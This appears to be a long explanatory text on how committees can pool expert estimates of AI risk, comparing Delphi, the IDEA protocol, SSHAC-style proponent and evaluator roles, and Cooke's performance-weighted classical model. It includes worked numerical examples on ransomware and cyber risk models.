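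The puzzle depends on the assumption that people start with the same probabilities. Robert Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two rational people who do so cannot go on disagreeing if each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. The theorem does not apply to people who start with different probabilities.

Suppose a sceptic puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned participant puts it at 25%. They see the same evidence and agree that it is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it is not. By Bayes's rule, each should multiply their odds by ten, which moves the sceptic to about 1% and the concerned participant to about 77%. The gap between them grows from 25 percentage points to 76, even though they responded to the evidence in the same way.

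The two findings about worried participants are also consistent with sincere disagreement. A belief that AI will eventually become uncontrollable should affect long-range forecasts more than short-range ones. People also reasonably treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think, as Prelec's truth serum assumes, so those with high estimates will tend to guess that other people's estimates are high too.

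The later collaboration gives more support to the worldview explanation. Rosenberg and colleagues found that participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, though the researchers themselves judged the summaries and some participants still complained that the other side misunderstood them. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would shift their views. The concerned participants gave theory more weight and doubted that past rates of change were a useful guide. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast, similarly traces the dispute over existential risk to different assumptions about cause and effect.

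Other results from the collaboration are harder to classify. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried by 2030. One of the most informative for the concerned group was whether AI safety researchers would change their minds, but the median sceptic said they would learn nothing from this. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably treated changes of opinion among people they trusted as a sign of new evidence. That is reasonable, but it means an argument from the other side has little effect until someone on one's own side accepts it.

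Neither side has a better forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute later scored the 2022 forecasts on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall. A companion article, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, found no correlation between people's accuracy on those questions and their beliefs about existential risk.

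The tournament ended before ChatGPT came out, and the collaboration took place just after GPT-4's release, so their estimates are a poor guide to what the same people would say today. In 2025 the institute began publishing results from a standing panel of several hundred experts. On questions about AI progress and its effects over the next few years and decades, there was seldom much difference between superforecasters and experts, or between computer scientists and economists, but individual experts still disagreed widely. This suggests that a person's profession explains less of the disagreement than the tournament seemed to show, although most of the panel's questions were not about extinction.

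The cruxes can be used to test the two explanations, because participants recorded in advance how each answer would change their estimates. If METR finds the abilities described in the question and the sceptics raise their estimates as they predicted, they were sincere about what would persuade them. If the sceptics instead find reasons not to raise their estimates, entrenchment becomes more plausible. The test won't be perfect. Rosenberg and colleagues note that a sceptic asked to imagine a "yes" may picture something harmless that only technically meets the definition, while a concerned participant pictures something alarming.

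Scientists who work with their opponents also report mixed results. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participants said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated. Participants were judging whether they or their opponents had been open-minded, so the 34% may be too high.

### Paying people to disagree

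If members will argue for their own side anyway, a committee could try to use that. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole made the economic case for this in *Advocates* (1999). They asked why courts rely on two opposing lawyers when one neutral investigator could look for evidence on both sides.

Suppose a committee will keep its current damage figure unless someone finds solid evidence that it should be higher or lower. If evidence turns up on both sides, it cancels out and the figure stays. Each search costs $1,000 in time and has a 40% chance of finding evidence. The committee can't observe how hard anyone searches, so it can only pay searchers based on its final decision.

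If the committee hires one investigator, it must pay a bonus when the figure changes, or the investigator has no reason to search. Searching on one side changes the figure 40% of the time, and searching on both sides raises that only to 48%, because discoveries on opposite sides cancel out. The second search adds so little to the chance of a bonus that the investigator won't do it unless the bonus is at least $12,500. The committee then pays $6,000 on average for $2,000 worth of work. If each search succeeded half the time, no bonus would be large enough to make the second search worthwhile.

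Suppose the committee hires one advocate to look for evidence that the figure should be higher and another for evidence that it should be lower. Each gets a bonus if the figure moves their way, which happens 24% of the time when both search. A bonus of about $4,170 is enough to make the effort worthwhile. The committee then pays about $2,000 on average, so it gets a proper search on both sides of the question for a third of the price.

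Builders of rival risk models already have a similar incentive, because they gain if the committee prefers their figure. They may find errors that a neutral reviewer on a small fee would miss. But the example assumes that advocates can't hide or invent evidence and that the committee can recognise good evidence. Much of the dispute over AI risk models is about judgements that nobody can verify. The argument also works best when the two sides have similar resources, and an AI developer can usually afford far more research than its critics. Builders also gain no advantage over their rivals by exposing an error that all the models share.

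Some evidence suggests that structured advocacy brings out more information. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues compared groups that followed an advocacy procedure with groups that talked freely. The advocacy groups discussed more of what everyone knew and more of what only one member knew. Given Winquist and Larson's finding, the second increase is the one that should improve decisions.

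### Assigned and sincere dissenters

A committee whose members all agree can ask someone to argue the other side. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) tested this in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* with business students who worked on a company's strategy. In some groups, some members had to criticise the plan the others had made. In other groups, they had to produce an alternative plan from opposing assumptions. Assessors rated the recommendations from both kinds of group higher than those from groups that tried to reach a consensus. The consensus groups were happier with their decisions and keener to keep working together.

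*Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that had a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone had been told to disagree. The groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions. Colleagues know that a role-player may not mean the objections, and the role-player has less reason to keep pressing them.

The two experiments are compatible, since an assigned critic can be better than no critic and worse than a sincere one. Both measured the quality of plans or ideas, so neither shows that dissent makes a probability estimate more accurate. An AI risk committee that includes rival model builders already has sincere dissenters. They will press their objections, including wrong ones, harder than an assigned critic would. The art exhibition experiment showed that competitors also mark down good work. An assigned critic is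 most useful on the points where the builders agree, because nobody else on the committee has a reason to question those points.

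## Do anonymous rounds and assigned roles keep advocacy in check?

Someone who has defended her own risk model in front of colleagues finds it hard to back down. A chair can make backing down easier by hiding who gave which estimate, as Delphi does. The chair can also let the people who built the models argue for them while others judge, as in a procedure that earthquake specialists devised for nuclear plants. The IDEA protocol, which researchers have already used to estimate AI risk, keeps Delphi's private estimates but lets the experts talk to one another.

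### Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed Delphi in the 1950s. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early trial in *An Experimental Application of the Delphi Method to the Use of Experts* (1963). Seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, and their last from 167 to 360. The trial showed that Delphi can bring estimates closer together, but it couldn't show whether they become more accurate, because nobody has ever learned the right number.

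A Delphi usually goes like this:

1. The organiser sends every member the same question, and each member answers privately, with reasons.
2. The organiser circulates the median, the spread of the answers and the reasons, without names.
3. Members keep or change their estimates, and those far from the median explain why.
4. The organiser repeats the last two steps until the answers settle, usually after two or three rounds, and takes the median or mean of the final estimates.

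Anonymity mainly helps members who are protecting a reputation or deferring to someone senior. A builder can lower her estimate from 0.3 to 0.2 without anyone noticing, and a junior researcher can contradict his employer's chief scientist. Anonymity doesn't stop a member who wants a particular decision from reporting 0.8 to pull up the mean, and colleagues won't know whom to ask for an explanation. They may also recognise a builder by the reasons she gives, because AI risk modeling is a small field.

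Delphi has a fairly good record against ordinary meetings. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Gene Rowe and George Wright, 1999) reviewed studies comparing the two, and Delphi groups were more accurate in five, less accurate in one, and about as accurate in the rest. Delphi groups were also more accurate than the plain average of people's separate estimates in twelve studies and less accurate in two. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets on an estimation task* (Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong, 2011) found a smaller advantage over meetings in an experiment that gave 227 people ten factual questions. Delphi did better on two questions and about as well on the other eight, and the overall difference was not statistically significant.

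We can learn little about advocacy from these results, because most participants in the older studies were students answering general-knowledge questions, with no reason to prefer one answer to another. Rowe and Wright discuss the possibility that Delphi works because well-informed members hold firm and the others move towards them, as happened in the online network experiment. A stubborn advocate could draw the others in the same way.

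A large panel limits how much any one advocate can change the result. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a Delphi study in which 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk. For 18 of them, the experts' average estimate was at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if organisations and governments added no new safeguards. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. If one panellist changed an answer from 10% to 100%, the mean would rise by only a third of a percentage point.

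A leaning shared by many panellists is a bigger problem. If a tenth of the panel each answered 30 points too high, the mean would rise by about 3 points, and anonymous rounds would not reveal the error. The panellists study AI risk, manage it or make policy about it, and some probably chose that work because they were already worried. MIT concludes that AI needs stronger controls and enforceable rules. A panellist who already wanted such rules had a motive to answer high, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

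The MIT figures also have a weakness unrelated to motives, which is that they can't be combined into an overall chance of catastrophe without knowing how much the risks overlap. If each of the 18 risks had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if they all described the same event. Some do overlap, since "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks" are separate entries, so the figure implied by the panel's answers lies somewhere in between. The percentages are even harder to interpret because "catastrophic" covers a million deaths, $100 billion in damage and the collapse of privacy. An organiser could have asked the panel for the chance of at least one catastrophe of each kind.

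### IDEA: a private estimate, then a conversation

The cyber risk models described earlier used the IDEA procedure, which stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Experts estimate privately, talk, and revise privately before the organiser combines the results. The discussion is supposed to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and the experts don't have to agree at the end. Because the organiser has everyone's first estimate, they can see whether the others moved towards an advocate's view after the discussion.

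Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried the protocol on the step of a cyberattack in which criminals who have entered a company's network develop and install malware. They told the experts that a criminal group without AI succeeds 25% of the time, then asked how likely success would be if the group had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. They set the difficulty levels using five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The tasks ranged from one that the fastest human team solved in 7 minutes to one that took five and a half hours.

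The researchers invited twenty specialists in AI and cybersecurity from think tanks, universities, research laboratories and government. Eleven accepted, but two of them couldn't attend and two more left after an hour. The researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misread the question. For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read and make an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half minutes to revise their estimate.

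The organisers split the participants into two groups, separating colleagues from the same organisation. Both groups read the same material but came to different conclusions. Group A thought many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI system that could solve hard exercises would help them a great deal. Group B thought the exercises were too tidy to be much evidence about real malware, and that few criminals would know how to use such a system well.

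Murray and colleagues published the individual answers, which show how the five minutes of discussion affected them. These are the estimates for the fourth task, which had taken the fastest human team about four hours.

| | First estimates | Second estimates | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55, 40, 60% | 60, 55, 60% | 51.7% | 58.3% |
| Group B | 35, 32% | 33, 33% | 33.5% | 33% |

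Discussion removed most of the disagreement within each group, but the gap between the groups grew from 18 points to 25. There were only five people, and one expert's move from 40% to 55% accounts for most of that increase. On the second and third tasks, the gap narrowed by a point or two. Still, an organiser who had convened only one group would have reported either near-agreement on 58% (group A) or perfect agreement on 33% (group B).

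This can happen without an advocate. A few people talked, found a line of reasoning that sounded right and settled on it. An advocate would only need to supply that line of reasoning. A committee can guard against this with little effort by splitting into two groups that don't talk to each other until both have given their second estimates. If the two groups disagree, the committee learns that the agreement within each group depended on who was in it.

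Discussion also worked as the protocol intends. On the easiest task, one member of group B first answered 75%, while the other two answered 25% and 25.5%. After the discussion, that member lowered the answer to 30%, which suggests that the others had cleared up a mistake. The experts also discovered that they had made different assumptions about the defenders' strength, the time available and whether the AI system could solve a task once or reliably. The full method that Murray and colleagues published later clarifies the question of reliability by defining a solvable task as one that the system completes more than nine times out of ten.

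Group B's estimates stayed close to the 25% that the organisers had supplied. Its members may have thought that AI would make little difference, or they may have been reluctant to move far from the number they were given. Pierre-François Gimenez was both an author of the study and a named participant, but because the answers were anonymous, nobody can tell from them whether that mattered.

### Nine experts and fifty estimates

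For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the same organisation approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one of the report's nine risk models, in which a criminal gang of about ten people attacks small and medium-sized companies with ransomware. Each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, giving a range and a written reason for each of the 50 estimates. They first worked alone, then joined an online discussion run by superforecasters, and then made the estimates again. Three of the pilot's named participants were among the report's authors by then.

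The experts disagreed most about quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and they disagreed more as the AI system became more capable. They differed less about probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 1. On attacker numbers, some pointed out that the hardest part of joining a ransomware gang isn't technical. LockBit, a well-known gang, had asked newcomers for a one-bitcoin deposit. Others thought criminals could start on their own with old, publicly available ransomware code. One of the most disputed probabilities was that the victim would pay, because nobody knew if an AI system good at hacking would also be good at negotiating.

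An expert whose estimate is far from everyone else's has some reason to doubt it and give a wider range. To test whether the nine experts did this, the researchers calculated, for each one, the rank correlation between the width of their ranges and the distance of their best guesses from the group's mean. A correlation of 1 would mean that an expert's ranges always widened as their guesses moved away from the mean, and 0 would mean no connection. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38.

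So some experts allowed for their own disagreement with the group, and others hardly did. A low score may reflect good private evidence rather than advocacy, since an expert with such evidence would also give a narrow range far from the group. Large quantities tend to produce both wide ranges and large disagreements, which can create a correlation on its own, so a high score doesn't prove humility. A chair could reasonably use the score to decide whom to question first.

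The IDEA protocol does less to check the people who build the risk model. The nine experts put numbers into a model that others had designed. They could argue that a probability should be lower, but the builders had already chosen the steps of the attack, the figures without AI and the wording of the questions. The researchers also acknowledge that experts who review a finished set of figures may stay too close to it. They suggest that several experts could instead build their own risk models and then try to reconcile them.

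### Separating arguing from judging

The earthquake specialists started with existing rival models. After the two American nuclear studies disagreed, the agencies and the industry sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published its guidance in 1997. Its members, Budnitz and colleagues, found that earlier studies had asked experts to argue for a model, weigh all the models and speak for the whole field, often at the same time, and that no one was clearly responsible for the result.

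SSHAC assigned these jobs to proponents, evaluators and an integrator, who is also responsible for the result. The integrator is normally a team of two or three, because one person rarely knows the science, the risk calculations and how to question experts.

In the fullest version of the procedure, the integrator chooses a panel of evaluators and gives them all the same data. Proponents present their models and debate them with the panel. The evaluators must be able to explain each argument back to the person who made it, even if they disagree. The integrator interviews each evaluator separately, shows the panel how their judgements affect the final hazard estimate, and lets them revise those judgements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (2018) organises the work around three workshops, on the data, the alternative models and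 feedback.

The evaluators normally have an equal say in how much weight each model gets, and the models' weights usually differ. If five evaluators give a model 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 30% of the weight, it gets 20%, however many people built it and however hard they argued. This stops builders from turning committee seats into weight for their own work. It also makes use of their enthusiasm, since a proponent is supposed to make the best case for a model.

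Budnitz and colleagues say that equal weights make sense only if the evaluators are equally informed and credible, and are either independent of one another or about equally dependent. Specialists in one field have read the same papers and can't be independent, so SSHAC deliberately gives them all the same evidence and arguments. Their agreement at the end therefore counts for less. Delphi organisers who want independent opinions would try to avoid this sharing.

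The integrator may also blur the separation by asking an evaluator to act as a proponent for a while to explain a particular model, and then to go back to judging. An evaluator who built the model would have to set aside months of familiarity with it at will. The forensic experts in Murrie's experiment shifted their scores towards the side they thought had hired them, so telling people they are neutral evaluators might shift their judgements in a useful direction. Nobody seems to have tested this with people judging their own models.

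### Four kinds of agreement and four levels of effort

SSHAC also changed what a panel has to agree on. Budnitz and colleagues distinguish four kinds of consensus:

1. Every expert believes in the same model or the same value.
2. Every expert gives the same probability distribution, which states how likely each possible value is.
3. The experts agree that a combined distribution represents the panel.
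4. The experts agree that a combined distribution represents the whole informed scientific community.

The procedure aims for the fourth kind of agreement, on the spread of opinion in the field, which the committee thought was potentially the easiest to reach. Suppose one member of an AI risk panel thinks a criminal group has a 0.1 chance of breaking into a network, and another thinks the chance is 0.3. They may never agree on the chance, but they could agree that about half the specialists they know are near each figure. Neither has to concede anything, which removes part of the reason for advocacy. Each evaluator gives their own judgement and then separately estimates the spread of opinion in the field.

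The later guidelines instead define the target as the centre, body and range of "technically defensible interpretations", which emphasises whether a view is well supported. That suits AI risk better, because a few employers could dominate a count of opinions. It also gives more power to the people who decide what is defensible.

Most decisions don't justify the full procedure, so SSHAC defined four levels.

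| Level | Who weighs the models | How other experts take part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An integrator, mainly from published work | Little or no direct contact |
| 2 | An integrator | The integrator consults builders and data specialists |
| 3 | An integrator's team | Builders and data specialists debate in workshops |
| 4 | A panel of evaluators, led by an integrator | Workshops and separate interviews |

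The original guidance concentrated on level 4. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, later users gained extensive experience with level 3, and the 2018 update gives that level a stronger framework. Level 3 costs less to run and keeps the debate between proponents, but a single team does both the evaluating and the integrating.

### Objections and replies

The simplest objection is cost. Budnitz and colleagues wrote for sponsors with large budgets and accepted that others could not devote "vast resources" to a study. AI risk models also go out of date much faster than geological ones, and the AI systems considered in a two-year review may no longer be in use when it ends. The lower levels partly address these problems, and the 2018 guidelines include a procedure for deciding whether to keep, refine or replace an existing study.

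Critics can also object that the integrator has too much power. Under certain conditions the integrator may give less weight to an evaluator, or remove one, such as the expert who was certain of total destruction. Budnitz and colleagues reply that the integrator isn't a "super-expert" who picks the best model. The evaluators can see how the integrator combines their judgements, and the integrator must document and defend any unequal weights. Independent reviewers also follow the project. These safeguards make a biased integrator easier to catch, but they are less useful if the sponsor has chosen an integrator and reviewers who all lean the same way.

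The most serious objection to the procedure is that nobody can show it gives better answers. Suppose 60 nuclear sites each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of earthquake shaking above a certain strength. There is about an 84% chance that no site exceeds that level in 30 years. If the true hazard is three times higher, the chance is still about 58%. Decades of records would therefore barely help distinguish an accurate study from one that underestimates the hazard by a factor of three.

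Assigned roles kept model builders from judging their own models in PEGASOS, a level 4 study of earthquake hazard at Swiss nuclear plants, but the people best able to judge the study itself still had a stake in the outcome. The plants' operators paid for the study, which produced high hazard estimates. Jens-Uwe Klügel, who worked at one of the plants, argued in *Problems in the application of the SSHAC probability method for assessing earthquake hazards at Swiss nuclear power plants* (2005) that the procedure had let the experts' uncertainties accumulate and that the results didn't fit the record of past earthquakes. Roger Musson and colleagues replied in *Evaluating hazard results for Switzerland and how not to do it* (2005) that his tests were unsound. Klügel's employer stood to gain from a lower estimate, and several of his opponents had worked on the study.

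Outside review is only a partial check. The National Research Council panel that had examined the earlier dispute reviewed SSHAC's guidance early on and again when it was complete, and Budnitz and colleagues thank the panel for its advice. Such a review can find weak reasoning, but the panel had no outcomes to check the results against. Kevin Coppersmith, who had been a member of SSHAC, co-wrote the 2018 guidelines, which draw on many projects that he and his co-authors regard as successful, in the United States and in countries such as Canada, Spain and Japan. The main benefits they expect are regulatory assurance and stability, which a study can provide without being accurate.

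Defenders can fairly answer that SSHAC set out only to describe what informed scientists currently know about rare earthquakes and to stop the result from depending on accidents of procedure. It never promised to discover the truth about such earthquakes. This more modest claim could be tested by having two panels follow the same guidance on the same question without contact. If their answers differed as much as those of groups A and B, the procedure would have failed by its own standard.

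### A SSHAC-style review of two cyber risk models

For example, a regulator might use such a review for two AI risk models of ransomware attacks. The figures here are invented. Model A is the earlier ransomware example, in which 200 gangs cause $100 million of damage a year without AI and $225 million with it. Model B also assumes that AI attracts newcomers, which raises the number of gangs to 600 and the yearly damage to $675 million. AI therefore adds $125 million of damage a year in model A and $575 million in model B.

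The regulator is the sponsor. It pays for the review and sets the question, but it doesn't choose the pooling rule in advance, because Budnitz and colleagues list doing so as a fault of earlier studies. The builders of the two models are the proponents. Incident responders, insurers and the AI companies supply data and answer questions, but they don't weigh the models.

The five evaluators know both AI and cybercrime, and none of them built either model. They would be hard to find, since the regulator would have to approach about 24 people if they accepted at the same rate as in the ransomware study. The integrator is a team of three: a cybersecurity specialist, a risk analyst from an industry such as nuclear power, and someone who has run elicitations. Two or three reviewers with no connection to either model follow the work from the start.

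At the first workshop, the integrator runs both models on the same data and shows that they differ only in the number of gangs. At the second, the proponents argue about that number. Model B's builder says that newcomers can combine old ransomware code with an AI system's technical help. Model A's builder answers that a new gang still needs money, contacts and a reputation for carrying out its threats. The integrator then interviews the evaluators separately, and they give model B 10%, 20%, 20%, 30% and 70% of the weight. The average is 30%, which puts the extra damage at $260 million. Equal weights would have given $350 million.

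At the third workshop, the integrator shows the panel that the result would be $215 million without the evaluator who said 70%, and asks her to explain. If she has records of new gangs forming with the help of AI, the others should raise their weights. Suppose instead that she has only a strong impression, and that all five, including her, think about a fifth of informed specialists would favour model B. An integrator who aims to represent the community would use 20% and report $215 million. An integrator who asks only whether a view is technically defensible would have to judge her view on that basis, and might keep the $260 million.

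Either way, the integrator publishes both figures and the reasons for choosing between them. The report should say that the panel sees two distinct possibilities, because nobody on it expects $260 million in particular. Security companies count active ransomware gangs, so before the evaluators finish, they can write down how many gangs they would expect in a year if each model were right. Other things also affect the number, but a count close to 600 would give the regulator a good reason to reconvene the panel.

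## Should members be weighted by their record?

Most of the rules described so far give every member the same weight, so someone who habitually gives ranges that are too narrow counts as much as a careful estimator. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed a method he calls the classical model, which weights experts by how well they answer questions that the organisers can check.

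The organisers mix these "seed questions" with the questions they need answered. Seed questions come from the experts' own field, and the organisers know the answers or soon will, but the experts don't. Experts answer every question with three numbers, their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. For example, an expert asked how many ransomware attacks a register will record next month might answer 20, 50 and 90. This means the expert sees a 5% chance of fewer than 20 attacks, an even chance of fewer than 50, and a 5% chance of more than 90.

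### Scoring ten answers

The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert's percentiles are right, 5% of the true answers should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. Here are the results of three invented experts on ten seed questions.

| | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Calibration score |
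|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | |
| Expert A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Expert B | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.10 |
| Expert C | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.000005 |

In *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, Cooke measures the distance between the expected and actual shares with the statistic 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ), where N is the number of questions, sᵢ is the actual share in an interval and pᵢ is the expected share. The statistic is 20 × [0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45)], or about 0.89, for expert A and about 27.3 for expert C.

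The calibration score is the p-value of a chi-square test with three degrees of freedom. It gives the approximate probability that someone whose percentiles were exactly right would do at least as badly as this expert by chance. Expert A's 0.83 is the highest score anyone can get on ten questions. Expert C's ranges should have contained nine of the ten true answers but contained only two, which would almost never happen by chance.

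Experts could score well on calibration by always giving very wide ranges, so Cooke adds an information score that rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that covers every expert's percentiles and the true answer, and typically extends it by 10% at each end. An expert's percentiles divide this interval into sections. The information score is Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/bᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability the expert gives to section i and bᵢ is that section's share of the interval's length. If the extended interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60, a range half as wide, scores 1.15.

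An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their average information score. Suppose expert A has an average information score of 0.55, while B and C, who give narrower ranges, each have 1.15. Then A gets 80% of the weight, B gets 20% and C gets about 0.001%. Calibration scores can differ by factors of thousands, but information scores rarely differ by more than a small factor, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration.

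Finally, experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined estimate the best score on the seed questions. Any cut-off between 0.10 and 0.83 would leave expert A with all the weight. Cooke includes a cut-off so that experts can maximise their long-run expected score only by reporting percentiles they believe.

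This scheme works well when a builder sincerely trusts her own work too much, because her ranges will be too narrow and her answers will get less weight. It works less well against deliberate advocacy, since a member can answer the seed questions honestly and exaggerate on the question that matters. One version makes this easier by using each expert's information score on the question at hand, so that experts can reduce their own weight where they know little. If two experts have equal calibration scores and answer 30, 50, 70 and 40, 50, 60 on the final question, the second gets 68% of the weight because her range is narrower. An advocate with a good record can therefore gain influence by feigning certainty on the final question, where nobody will check her answer.

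### Tests on real panels

Experts are often poorly calibrated. Cooke reports that only 140 of the 530 experts in studies from 2006 to 2019 would pass a conventional test of calibration at the 5% level. Weighting members by their record could therefore improve a committee's judgments considerably.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies, on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety. Performance weights did better in all but one, but this comparison favored them because it used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with about 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. In a study with ten seed questions, for example, they did this for all 45 ways of choosing two test questions. On this test, performance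 weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If there were no real difference, the chance of that would be about one in a thousand.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights had a better combined score than equal weights in 42 of them because their ranges were narrower. On the held-back questions, equal weights had the better average calibration score, 0.54 compared with 0.43. A perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5, so neither figure is alarming. But a regulator worried about catastrophe might reasonably prefer a range that is too wide to one that is too narrow, and the combined score doesn't reflect that preference.

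Cooke and colleagues also checked how close the central estimates came to the truth. They compared three methods: averaging the experts' medians, combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result, and doing the same with performance weights. Errors under the first method were typically 1.46 times as large as under the second and 1.65 times as large as under the third. Going from the first method to the third therefore reduces the error by about 39%, not the 65% stated in the paper. Most of that reduction comes from combining full distributions. Moving from equal to performance weights reduces the error by only about 11%.

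For one question in a study for the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The correct answer was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200. A committee can therefore get much of the benefit without ranking its members, by asking them for ranges and combining the resulting distributions instead of averaging their medians.

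Averaging the ends of the experts' ranges isn't a proper way to combine them. If one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, averaging the ends gives a range from 5 to 6, which both experts consider unlikely.

### Clemen's criticism and Cooke's reply

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), Robert Clemen, a decision analyst at Duke University, questioned whether the method gives experts a reason to be honest on each question, and how well it performs on questions that were not used to set the weights.

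Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, answered the first by arguing that rewarding individual answers and finding well-calibrated experts are different goals. He imagined two forecasters who each give a probability of rain for 1,000 days, using 5%, 15% and so on up to 95% for 100 days each. It rains on 5% of the days the first forecaster gave 5%, on 15% of the days she gave 15%, and so on. It never rains when the second forecaster says less than 50% and always rains when he says more. The Brier penalty averages 0.168 for the first forecaster and 0.083 for the second, so it favours the one whose stated probabilities are badly wrong.

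Someone planning a picnic might favour the second forecaster too, since he is always on the right side of 50%. The first forecaster is more useful to a committee that will multiply a stated probability by an amount of damage, because events she gives a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. But if a member's probabilities were as consistently wrong as the second forecaster's, the committee would do better to learn how to correct them than to give that member no weight.

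Clemen and Cooke got different results on Clemen's second question. Clemen removed one seed question at a time, set the weights with the others and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights won in 9 of the 14 studies he examined, and nine or more wins would happen by chance about a fifth of the time. Cooke split the seed questions of 13 studies in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights won 20 of the 26 comparisons. If the methods were equally good, the chance of 20 or more wins would be about 0.5%. Cooke reported 0.12%, which is the chance of 21 or more.

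Colson and Cooke explain why Clemen's test is biased against performance weights. The test removes a question, which favours whoever answered it badly, and then scores the combined forecast on that question. Suppose one expert thinks a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads, another thinks it has a 20% chance, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. Weighting each expert by the probability they gave to the results gives them equal weight, so the combined forecast is 50%. If an analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined forecast gives the removed tail only a 32% chance. Repeating this for all ten tosses makes the method look about 87 times worse than it was.

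The objection is sound, but it doesn't show how much of Clemen's result the bias explains. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng applied the same procedure to more studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights across a set of 28 studies but not across a set of 40. Colson and Cooke reply that some of the figures differ greatly from those produced by the standard software. As with the violence-prediction tools discussed earlier, much of the favourable evidence comes from the method's inventor and his collaborators. In Cooke's case, though, the data are public, so outsiders can redo the analysis.

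In 2020, Cooke and colleagues used another method to test whether differences between experts were only luck. They shuffled each question's answers among the members of a panel, 1,000 times for each of the 49 studies. If the differences were only luck, the shuffled panels would score about the same as the real one. In 20 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce two or three such cases, so some experts are better calibrated than others.

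They argue that this also disproves the assumption that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights. That doesn't follow, because experts can differ in skill even if ten questions measure the difference too poorly for performance weights to be worth using.

### Why simple averages are hard to beat

John Bates and Clive Granger showed in *The Combination of Forecasts* (1969) how to choose weights that minimise the error of a combined forecast. In practice, a plain average has often done as well or better, which researchers call the "forecast combination puzzle". The usual explanation is that estimating the best weights from a short record adds its own error.

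Suppose two forecasters make independent errors that average zero, with average squared errors of 4 and 5. The best possible weights, 56% and 44%, give a combined squared error of 2.22, which is barely better than the 2.25 from equal weights. If a committee estimates the weights from ten past forecasts, luck will often make one forecaster look much better than they are, and the expected squared error rises to about 2.42, so the committee would do better on average to ignore the records and use equal weights.

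The result changes if the forecasters' squared errors are 1 and 10. Equal weights give a combined forecast with a squared error of 2.75, while weights estimated from ten forecasts give about 0.96, because even a short record is enough to identify the better forecaster.

How much experts differ in skill probably explains much of the difference between the two literatures. Professional economic forecasters use similar data and methods, so their skill is similar. In Cooke's studies, the best calibration score on a panel is generally at least 10,000 times the worst. Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights helped most where the best expert was very well calibrated. A committee should expect performance weights to help if some members are much better than others. It can't know whether they are until it has asked the seed questions.

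Luck can still distribute weight unfairly among good experts. Over many questions, a perfectly calibrated expert is about equally likely to get any score between 0 and 1. If two such experts give equally narrow ranges, there is a 50% chance that one will get more than twice the weight of the other, and a 10% chance that one will get more than ten times as much.

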